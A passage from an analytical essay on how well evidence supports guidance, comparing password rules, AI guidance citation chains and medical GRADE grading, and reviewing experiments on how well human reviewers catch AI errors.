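
NIST reversed its position in 2017, seven years after the experiment. In *NIST SP 800-63B, Section 5.1.1.2 Memorized Secret Verifiers*, it advised organisations against requiring periodic password changes, but told them to force a change if there was evidence of compromise. NIST's FAQ on *NIST Special Publication 800-63* gives the weakness that Zhang and colleagues had measured as the reason: attackers can apply the same common changes that users make, so regular changes give "a false sense of security".

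NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) went further and replaced "should not", which discourages a practice, with "shall not", which forbids it to anyone who claims to follow the guidelines. Organisations must still force a password change when there is evidence of compromise.

The bodies that now agree may not have reached their views independently either. Bentham's Gaze, a security blog, reported that NIST's 2017 text was largely similar to the 2015 password guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. NIST may have learned from the British guidance, or both bodies may have relied on the same research. The new advice has better support than the old mainly because researchers had tested the assumption behind the old rule.

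### What citations do in AI guidance

People remember the password rule because it turned out badly, and Greenberg chose to study a belief he had reason to question. So we can't use these two cases to estimate how often a widely repeated claim lacks good evidence. But they do show that a practice can be nearly universal for decades before anyone measures whether it works.

In AI guidance, citations often serve purposes other than providing evidence. Drafters cite laws that organisations must obey, tools that organisations can use, and earlier documents that the drafters took material from. Some US states cite one another's guidance for this last reason. In their 2026 guide for CSET, Crichton and colleagues state that their citations lead to resources on how to carry out each recommendation, "instead of providing evidence" for it.

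This aim is legitimate because a detailed manual will help a company that has already decided to test its AI system more than a study of whether testing reduces harm. Crichton and colleagues are also clear about what their citations are for, so any confusion would come from people who treat them as evidence.

The guide also has what Crichton and colleagues call a "provenance chain", which runs from the 52 source documents to CSET's harmonised recommendations, then to the guide's steps, and finally to outside resources. To produce the steps, the researchers split each recommendation into pairs of an action and its subject. For example, they drew four pairs, including "articulate mission", from the recommendation that an organisation articulate its mission, develop a strategy, and align its IT initiatives and systems with its goals. They then grouped all 814 pairs into 232 steps.

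A compliance officer can use such a chain to see which recommendation a step is meant to satisfy, and a researcher can use it to look for the documents behind that recommendation. But the chain ends at documents that recommend the practice, so it shows who gave the advice, not whether the advice works. If one of the 52 documents cites a good trial, the chain may help someone find it. If none does, CSET's framework adds almost no evidence of its own, because CSET set out to combine existing recommendations and would have included a common one whether or not it worked.

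Following the chain forwards has a similar limitation. A resource that explains how to red-team a model may show that organisations can do it, but not that red-teaming prevents harm.

Later writers could amplify a recommendation by citing CSET's framework, even if CSET made no mistake. Suppose CSET bases a recommendation on 20 documents, and ten later guides cite CSET in support of it. That creates 30 direct links and 200 two-step chains from a later guide to an original document. All 230 paths could exist even if no one had tested the practice.

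Practices can also gain status through citation. For example, reviewers treated the UK Government's "potential menu" as a list of best practices. This is milder than the transmutation Greenberg found, because the reviewers were judging what companies should do, not reporting a hypothesis as an experimental result. But someone who read only the review could easily think the measures had more support than the government had claimed.

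A recommendation can also have evidence behind it without citing any. NIST's 2025 clause against periodic password changes cites no study, although Zhang and colleagues had published relevant evidence 15 years earlier. The same section does cite research on other questions, such as whether password managers lead people to choose stronger passwords. Anyone who judged NIST's advice by its citations alone might prefer the 2004 appendix, which cited Shannon and gave passwords credit for mixing character types, a practice NIST now forbids organisations to require.

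Drafters may leave out a citation because they want to save space, because they think the evidence is well known, or because it comes from incident records that they cannot publish. A missing citation is therefore a reason to search for the evidence, using a procedure like the one set out later. Sometimes there will be none, as Burr discovered when he looked for data on passwords.

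## How medicine grades the evidence behind its recommendations

Panels that write medical guidelines routinely judge how good the evidence for a practice is, and many use a method called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Meneses-Echavez, Bidonde and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence to decision frameworks enabled structured and explicit development of healthcare recommendations*, reviewed 68 manuals for writing health guidelines. Of the organisations behind them, 88% grade the strength of their recommendations, and half of those use GRADE.

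GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. Certainty is how confident one can be that an estimated effect is close to the true effect or, in a guideline, that the estimate is good enough to support a recommendation. Strength is how firmly the guideline advises an action. A panel may be very certain that a drug has a small benefit and still advise against it because of the side effects.

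### From a question to a level of certainty

A panel first needs a precise question. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt et al., 2025) explains how to frame one by naming the population, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. For example, a panel could ask whether putting healthy infants (the population) to sleep on their backs (the intervention) instead of their fronts (the comparison) reduces sudden infant death syndrome (the outcome), in which an apparently healthy baby dies without explanation. "Does it matter how babies sleep?" would be too vague to answer.

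The panel then gathers the studies that address the question and rates the certainty of the evidence as a whole, separately for each outcome. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Randomised trials start at high because chance decides who gets the treatment, which makes the groups likely to be similar in other ways. Observational studies start at low because people who get a treatment may differ from those who don't in ways that affect the outcome, and statistical adjustment may not correct for those differences.

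Panels can lower the level of certainty for five reasons. One is risk of bias, meaning flaws in a study that could push its results in one direction. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia. Three trials with a low risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by an average of 1.0 day, but six with a high risk of bias found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers relied on the first three. With only the other six, they would have had to lower the level of certainty.

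Panels also lower the level of evidence when studies of the same treatment give very different results (inconsistency) or when the range of plausible effects is too wide to guide a decision (imprecision). For example, one trial of the antibiotic azithromycin for gum disease had only 28 patients, and its result was compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to a large harm.

Indirectness is a mismatch between the studies and the question. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, evidence is most certain when studies compare the treatments of interest in the population of interest and report the outcomes critical to the decision. Even well-conducted studies of a surrogate outcome, such as flaws found in an AI system, therefore provide weaker evidence about harm.

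The fifth reason is publication bias, which arises when studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues cite a comparison of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen 48 apparent successes out of 51, while the agency counted 38 out of 74. If ten guideline panels had relied on the journals, they would probably have agreed with each other, and all would have been too optimistic.

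A panel can also raise the level for three reasons, which mostly apply to observational studies. The most common is a large effect. A panel can consider going up one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it changes the risk at least fivefold, because hidden differences between groups seldom produce effects that large.

Another reason to raise the level is that larger doses of the treatment go with larger effects. This pattern can mislead, as when several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The cause was smoking, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. The last reason is that the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller, so the true effect may be larger than the studies suggest. In Core GRADE, a simplified version of the method, this is a reason not to lower the level, rather than a reason to raise it.

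The number of other guidelines that recommend the treatment is not one of these eight reasons. GRADE still leaves plenty to judgement. Some reviewers classify a study as having a high risk of bias after finding one serious problem, while others require two or three. Guyatt and colleagues admit that nobody knows how often such problems distort results, and that nobody is likely to find out. GRADE's advantage is that a panel has to record each judgement, so a critic can dispute a particular step.

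### Grading the advice on how babies sleep

No ethical researcher would randomly assign babies to sleep in a position suspected of killing them, so the evidence on sleeping position comes from observational studies and starts at low certainty. A review of these studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2.98 to 6.68.

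The panel would then check for the five problems. If it found none serious enough to lower the level, the size of the effect would justify going up one level, to moderate, but not two, because the estimate is below five.

Next, the panel would decide how strongly to recommend back sleeping. The World Health Organization (WHO) bases this mainly on certainty, people's values and preferences, the balance of benefits and harms, and the resources required. The balance of benefits and harms depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 babies who sleep on their backs die in this way. About 22 in every 10,000 front sleepers would then die, so moving them onto their backs would save 17 lives per 10,000 babies. If the deaths were a thousand times rarer, the evidence could be just as certain, but the change would save fewer than two lives per million.

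With the more common figure, a panel would probably make a strong recommendation. Back sleeping costs nothing, and almost all parents would accept some inconvenience to reduce the risk of losing a baby. Moderate certainty is also enough, because *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) says that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, the recommendation should be conditional except in special circumstances.

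These exceptions let panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence. The guideline *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* gives two examples. A strong recommendation may be appropriate if there is a serious threat to health, or if two options may work equally well but one is clearly less risky or costly.

*Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes guidance on managing meningococcal disease, which can kill quickly. The panel made strong recommendations on three of its five research questions, including one with only very low-quality evidence.

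The metformin panel stretched the exception further. It defended strong recommendations partly by citing the social, economic and personal impact of weight gain, and its belief that nearly all patients would accept the extra pills and side effects to avoid gaining weight. That may be true, but a panel could make a similar case for many treatments.

People who write AI guidance could apply the same exception to any practice meant to prevent a catastrophe. That might be justified, but a strongly worded recommendation would then mainly reflect how much is at stake.

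### Advice too obvious to grade

Some medical advice has no direct evidence because a study would be pointless. According to *Good or best practice statements* (2022), a panel can issue an ungraded "good practice statement" when it is highly certain that an action's benefits clearly outweigh its harms but the supporting evidence is indirect. For instance, surgeons should confirm that they have the right patient before operating. A trial of this check is unnecessary because it takes a few seconds and operating on the wrong person is obviously harmful.

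The "good practice statement" label is tempting for a panel that wants to give firm advice but has little evidence, because it removes the need for a rating. *GRADE guidance update on developing good practice statements* keeps five questions from earlier guidance that panels should ask before using the label. IR Sant Pau, a research institute that took part in the update, says in *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations* that the update is meant to prevent inappropriate or excessive use.

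A few AI practices might qualify. An organisation should know which version of a model it is running, because otherwise it cannot investigate or undo a fault. Testing a model before release looks just as obvious, but organisations need evidence to determine which tests to run, how much to spend on them, and whether a clean result will make people overconfident.

*Core GRADE 4* describes a related exception for treatments with such dramatic results that nobody thought a formal study worthwhile, such as adrenaline for anaphylactic shock and dialysis for terminal kidney failure. Before these treatments existed, patients almost always did badly, so doctors could see the difference without a control group. AI practices seldom meet this condition, because most organisations that skip one will have no disaster that year.

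*A taxonomy and framework for identifying and developing actionable statements in guidelines* (2021) distinguishes formal recommendations from good practice statements, research recommendations, implementation tips, and informal recommendations. It suggests that panels avoid informal recommendations, which differ from formal ones in how panels consider the evidence and develop the advice. Much AI guidance probably consists of informal recommendations and implementation tips.

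### Good procedure with weak evidence

Reviewers of medical guidelines often use a checklist called AGREE II. It has 23 items in six areas: scope and purpose, stakeholder involvement, rigour of development, clarity of presentation, applicability, and editorial independence. Reviewers use the eight items on rigour to check, among other things, whether the panel searched for evidence systematically, considered harms as well as benefits, linked its recommendations to evidence, and had outside experts review the guideline.

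*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applied those eight items to 76 guidelines that the main European and American heart societies published between 2013 and 2024. The average score was 29 out of 56. The guidelines scored 6.3 out of 7 both for weighing benefits and risks and for linking recommendations to evidence, but only 2.0 for clear criteria for selecting that evidence.

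A guideline can score well for linking recommendations to evidence even if the evidence is weak. The European guidelines scored 6.0 out of 7 on that item, but about half of their recommendations rested on expert opinion. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) notes that appraisal tools commonly focus on how a guideline was developed and on its form, and that only a few address the quality of the evidence.

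The institute's standards also allow for missing evidence. They require guideline panels to use a systematic review, but a review that finds no high-quality studies still meets the requirement. This is sensible, because patients with rare diseases also need advice. But it means that certifying that a guideline followed good procedure would not show that its recommended treatments work.

Heart disease is one of the most heavily researched areas of medicine, yet only a minority of its recommendations have good evidence behind them. Of the more than 10,900 recommendations Gomes and colleagues counted, only 14% had the highest level of evidence, meaning several randomised trials or one large one. Another 40% rested on a single trial or observational studies, and 46% on expert opinion. The proportion with the highest level stayed about the same over the twelve years studied.

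Almost half of the recommendations (49%) were in the strongest class. Even if that class included every recommendation with the highest level of evidence, at least 71% of the strong recommendations would rest on weaker evidence. These societies use their own grading system, not GRADE, so the strong recommendations may not all break GRADE's rule. But a reader can't assume that strong advice in cardiology rests on strong evidence.

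The same guidelines are very influential, averaging 681 citations each per year on Google Scholar. As with the papers on muscle disease, later authors can keep citing a recommendation without adding any evidence for it.

It would be unreasonable to expect trials behind most recommendations in AI guidance. Cardiology's advantage is that its guidelines mark which recommendations rest on opinion, whereas CSET's merged list of 258 recommendations gives AI developers no such labels.

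### When medicine counts documents

People who write about medical guidelines sometimes treat repetition as a reason for a recommendation too. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, *Implementation Science*, 2022) describes a checklist to help panels write clear guidelines. After drafting the checklist, the team compared it with seven existing tools for guideline developers and looked for anything they had missed.

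The research team decided in advance to allow a new item if there was evidence that it made people more likely to take up a guideline's content, if the team agreed that it had practical value, or if more than one existing tool recommended it. Some of the advice they added, such as making recommendations easy to find on the page, is justified as "found in more than one existing guidance document".

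This can do little harm, because the advice concerns layout and most of the checklist has some research behind it. But the three existing tools that supported the advice on making recommendations easy to find were not fully independent, since one was compiled from a collection of guideline manuals that included the other two.

### What happens when researchers test accepted practices

Researchers sometimes test a treatment that doctors already use and find it no better than a simpler alternative or no treatment. They call this a medical reversal. A well-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of saving lives.

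The researchers tested three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the matching placebos. These two drugs had improved the surrogate outcome, the extra beats, but more than doubled the death rate. Before the trial, heart specialists could all have agreed on the treatment because they could see the extra beats disappear.

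Guidelines can also be wrong because they extend a result from one group of patients to another. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) describes one such case. National stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the leg, despite little trial evidence in people who had just had a stroke. When researchers tested thigh-length stockings on about 2,500 stroke patients, clots formed in 10.0% of those who wore them and 10.5% of those who did not. Adverse events affected 5% of those who wore the stockings and 1% of those who did not. A panel using GRADE could have rated the evidence as less certain before the trial because it was indirect.

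*A decade of reversal* (2013), led by Vinay Prasad, reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and 79 (22%) were inconclusive.

Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) reported the result as evidence that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. But the 40% refers only to practices that researchers chose to test and whose results were published in one journal. Researchers have more reason to test a practice when they doubt it, and editors may prefer to publish surprising results.

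Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, and 100 of them do not work. Researchers test 40 of the 100 that fail, because doctors have become suspicious of them, but only 60 of the 900 that work. Then 40% of the tested practices fail, although only 10% of all practices do. A 40% failure rate among tested practices could also be lower than the true rate, if researchers avoid testing practices that everyone takes for granted. We cannot tell from the sample alone whether the true rate is higher or lower.

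Other samples have given quite different rates. The table includes a study of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology*.

| Study | What it covered | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
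| The oncology study | Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The studies also used different methods. The second and third included only randomised trials and excluded reversals that a later systematic review had refuted. So the table does not show that cancer doctors choose better treatments than other doctors do.

The word "reversal" also overstates some of the findings. One of the 396 reversals, of annual breast cancer screening for women in their forties, is based on a trial of about 161,000 women. Those offered screening had a 17% lower rate of death from breast cancer, with a confidence interval from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase. This does not establish a benefit or rule one out. For just over half of the 396 reversals, Herrera-Perez and colleagues found a systematic review that confirmed the result. For the rest, they found an inconclusive review or none.

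These studies still show that hundreds of practices were in use, and often recommended in guidelines, before a trial failed to find them better than the alternative. Acceptance by the medical profession doesn't guarantee that a treatment works. But we can't take 40% or 13% as the chance that a common AI practice is useless.

### What carries over to AI

An AI standards body could easily adopt medicine's way of recording judgements now. The Institute of Medicine asks panels to explain each recommendation, summarise the evidence and its gaps, state what part opinion and values played, and describe any disagreements. The AI body could also name the population, intervention, comparison and outcome for each practice, which would expose recommendations too vague to test.

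Knowing about disagreements would be particularly useful, because dissent can be more informative than another endorsement. For example, readers should know if three panel members opposed a practice because they had seen it fail.

Medicine's experiments would be harder to copy, although they do test organisational practices as well as drugs. For example, Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 20 intensive care units to two groups. To try to stop the spread of two kinds of antibiotic-resistant bacteria, all staff in ten units had to wear gloves and gowns for every contact with a patient. The other ten units carried on as usual.

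Patients in the units that required gloves and gowns picked up 1.7 fewer of these bacteria per 1,000 days of care. The confidence interval ran from 6.2 fewer to 2.7 more, so the true effect could be a useful reduction or a moderate increase. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this result as a reversal, but it might be better to call it imprecise. The trial included many patients, but the researchers assigned only 20 units to the two groups.

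There are fewer frontier AI developers than that. Suppose six of twelve developers follow a practice, and three of the twelve have a serious incident. Even if all three are among the six that don't follow the practice, this would happen by chance one time in eleven. Developers also choose their own practices, so one that follows many recommendations may have fewer incidents because it has more money or more cautious managers, much as coffee drinkers had more cancer because more of them smoked.

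Rare outcomes make this worse. If twelve developers each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of five years passing without one (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). Five years without a catastrophe would therefore barely rule out a risk that most people would consider intolerable.

Medicine can study some rare outcomes because it has so many patients. In a case-control study, researchers take people who had the outcome and similar people who did not, and compare how often each group had been exposed to the possible cause. AI researchers could do the same for fairly common harms, such as data leaks, by comparing organisations that had a leak with similar ones that did not. They would need good incident records and honest information about which practices each organisation had followed. This method cannot be used for a catastrophe that has never happened.

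AI systems also change much faster than drugs. A flecainide tablet today contains the same active ingredient as one from the 1980s, so the results of CAST still apply to it. A study of a safeguard might take two years, and by then developers may have replaced the models and attackers may have learned to bypass the safeguard. The practice itself can also change, as when Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause from its policy. A panel would have to lower its certainty for indirectness unless researchers could show that the result held across several generations of models.

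Health guidelines also address complicated practices. WHO's *Complexity and guidelines*, a chapter for its guideline handbook, covers how to frame questions and assess evidence when complexity matters. This guidance helps when "human oversight" means different things in a benefits office and a hospital, but it does not provide more organisations to compare.

AI researchers have an advantage over doctors in that they can run identical copies of a model thousands of times, with and without a safeguard. A company can also switch on a filter for a random half of its users' conversations. These experiments can be very precise, but they work best for safeguards that act on one conversation at a time, and they usually measure surrogate outcomes, such as how many harmful requests the model refuses.

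Practices that apply to a whole company, such as a rule for halting development, are much harder to test. A developer cannot follow such a rule for half of its conversations, and the few companies that have one did not adopt it at random. A comparison between companies would start at low certainty and probably drop to very low. A panel might still recommend the rule because the harm it might prevent is so great, but it should state how weak the evidence is.

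## Human oversight: a common recommendation compared with experiments

Many AI guidance documents recommend that a person review or approve an AI system's decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard that every legal regime relies on. Researchers can test this practice more easily than a rule for halting development, because they can plant errors in an AI system's output and count how many the reviewers catch.

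### What the policies ask people to do

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision, as when a judge decides whether to follow a computer's advice to release a defendant before trial.

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, read academic articles and news stories about AI regulation, and looked for documents about two controversial kinds of tool in the United States. One kind predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and the other helps child welfare workers in Allegheny County decide which families to investigate. Green kept only the documents that discussed how people should use or oversee algorithms, so the survey can't show how many policies leave oversight out. Most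 of the documents are laws or bills, not voluntary guidance.

| What the document emphasises | Laws and bills | Government guidance | Documents on the two tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting decisions made "solely" by automation | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Human discretion | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |

The best-known document in the first group is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Documents in the second group stress that staff may overrule the algorithm. Those in the third say that a person who rubber-stamps the algorithm's output does not count as meaningful oversight. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them: the reviewer must be able to overrule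 the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

The documents in each group use such similar words that Green found them easy to classify. Much of this similarity comes from a shared origin in the GDPR. Ten of the 20 documents in the first group are the GDPR itself and nine national laws that implement it, and most of the rest are laws and bills from outside the EU with similar restrictions.

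Green reports that policymakers who call for oversight appeal to values such as human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight advances them. When they do cite research on how people work with algorithms, they usually do so to express reservations. Green names three documents that do this, all in the "meaningful" group. So the bodies that looked at the research seem to have concluded that a person's presence was not enough.

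### Why people may be poor overseers

Green argues that people cannot do what any of the three kinds of policy expects of them. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to dismiss, because an agency can avoid them by having someone sign off on each decision. In high-stakes areas such as criminal justice, a person usually makes the final decision anyway.

Giving that person discretion helps only if they can tell good advice from bad. Psychologists have long known about automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and look less carefully at other evidence. For example, London police who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged about three times as many to be correct as actually were. People also reject good advice. US judges often overrule algorithms that recommend release, and several studies found that when they did, they treated Black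 defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green argues that the conditions for "meaningful" oversight do not solve this. Judges can already overrule the algorithm. Explanations of its output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training. A more basic problem is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

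Green did not search the experimental literature as systematically as a medical panel would. Green also cites one contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Pooling all the experiments that meet fixed criteria would be a better test.

### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is similar to the arrangement that oversight policies call for.

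Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, adjusted slightly for small samples.

That research mostly predates generative AI, so the same team has since built an automated version that AI agents keep up to date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

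The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. The experiments also varied widely, and the pooled figures mix accuracy with other measures such as speed. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap, on different kinds of AI, showed the same pattern.

Someone deciding whether to add a human reviewer to an AI system needs to know whether the two together do better than the AI alone. In the 2024 analysis, the answer depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

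One team of researchers tested both situations with the same experimental design. The AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. The AI also classified pictures of birds with 73% accuracy, but people reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, oversight will improve fewer decisions as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.

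### Whether reviewers catch errors

These experiments mostly measure how well people and AI perform a task together, but the purpose of oversight is often to catch rare, serious errors. Oversight can do this even while lowering overall accuracy. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, of which ten are disastrous and the rest are correct. A reviewer fixes five of the disastrous decisions but spoils 100 correct ones. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98.95%, so review would look like a failure. But leaving aside the reviewer's wages, review would be worthwhile if each disaster does more than 20 times as much harm as each spoiled decision.

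Average performance can also rise while people get worse at the cases that matter for oversight, those where the AI is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate after seeing correct AI feedback and 4.8 points less accurate after seeing incorrect feedback. At those rates, any AI that is right more than about a quarter of the time would raise average accuracy, even though readers would make more mistakes when it was wrong.

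We therefore need experiments that count the errors people catch to assess oversight as a safeguard. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. One was a billing program that ignored refunds. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

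Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). Without a reviewer, all 71 defective programs would have gone through, so oversight did some good. But participants gave little sign of knowing when they had missed the defect. In 79% of those attempts, they rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but it was often too general to expose the defect, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five attempts, they ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant. A record that a reviewer inspected the code and ran tests would therefore be poor evidence that the reviewer had caught the errors.

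In a breast cancer screening experiment described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Of the 14 cancers the tool missed, the typical reader found 71% without it but only 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases slightly less intently when using the tool.

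So seeing the tool's output made readers less likely to catch its errors. If the tool missed ten cancers, readers would find about seven of them without seeing its output and about four after seeing it. Seeing the output made their judgments less independent of the tool's, and a second guideline is weaker evidence for the same reason when its drafters have read the first.

The readers did better with false alarms, correctly clearing 39% of the healthy patients the tool had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without AI. Overseers may therefore be better at rejecting a mistaken warning than at noticing a missing one. The study was small, and the researchers had filled the test with the tool's mistakes, so the exact figures would not hold in a clinic.

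Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not always enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly and very experienced readers 46%. The system was simulated, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions that the figures cannot be applied directly to practice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms misled inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced readers called a scan normal.

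Larger errors are easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. They detected 29% of the ratings that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. But people don't always act on the errors they spot, and these experts often disagreed with a wrong rating without changing their own. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors who had classified a breast image correctly still changed their plan for the patient to match a mistaken AI estimate in 19.4% of cases.

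None of these experiments reproduces the situation that worries policymakers most, in which a reviewer approves thousands of good decisions before encountering a disastrous one. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* suggests that people would do worse in that situation. As a simulated AI became more accurate, participants were more likely to accept its false alarms, apparently because they had stopped looking closely. Experiments in which a third of the outputs contain hidden errors may therefore overestimate how many errors a reviewer would catch when errors are rare.

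By the standards used to grade medical evidence, there is fairly good evidence that reviewers miss many planted errors in laboratory tasks, but the evidence about rare disasters has low certainty because the studies address them only indirectly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes the whole field on similar grounds, since its controlled studies mostly use artificial checking tasks.

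### Whether better design would help

A supporter of oversight can reply that these experiments tested poor arrangements and that better ones would work, and some evidence supports this. *Check the box!* cites earlier studies in which people who had met a system's errors during training checked its later output more carefully. In the programming experiment, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

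The extra care may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because the second figure comes from six people.

Other attempts to improve oversight have had disappointing results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check an AI agent's work so that it showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The twelve participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident than before when they missed an error.

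Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people the AI's arguments for both possible answers to a question. This helped when the AI was wrong, but not overall. Across both versions of the experiment, 192 participants scored 71% with the help of a model that was right 75% of the time, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its answers. The models were much weaker than today's.

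The mammography results suggest that reviewers should record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Green also considers this promising. It costs more because the person must do the whole task instead of glancing at an answer, and saving labour may be why the organisation bought the AI. Organisations could also divide the work so that people and AI handle different parts. Combinations of this kind did better in *AutoAnalysis*, although the comparison was exploratory and does not show that the division caused the improvement.

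Some oversight designs work and others that look just as sensible do not, so Green proposes that institutions justify oversight with evidence before relying on it. A government agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. It would then test whether people can oversee the algorithm, starting with quick experiments on members of the public and moving on to the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and decide whether it could go ahead. Afterwards, the agency would monitor how staff used the algorithm. None of the 41 policies required such a test in advance.

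Under this proposal, an agency would have to assume that human oversight does not work until it had evidence otherwise. That seems right when an agency's main argument for using a risky system is that a person will catch its mistakes. The agency could test its reviewers by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many they find, as long as it removed the planted errors before anyone acted on them.

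Testing is harder where people disagree about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that an overseer may judge a hiring process fair despite statistics that suggest otherwise, so it is hard to tell whether the AI has unduly influenced the overseer. Small organisations may also lack the skills to run experiments. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) expects regulators to settle on something between experiments and simple checklists. A checklist is cheaper, but it mostly shows that an organisation has carried out the practice, which is only the first of the three senses in which a practice can work.

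### Oversight for accountability or dignity

Some people would want human oversight even if it caught no errors. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes it as a way to keep people in control of AI systems and accountable for them. If an AI system wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, a person should have to answer for it. Dignity is another reason. A family under investigation may be owed a hearing from someone who can respond to their circumstances, whether or not that person makes fewer mistakes than a computer.

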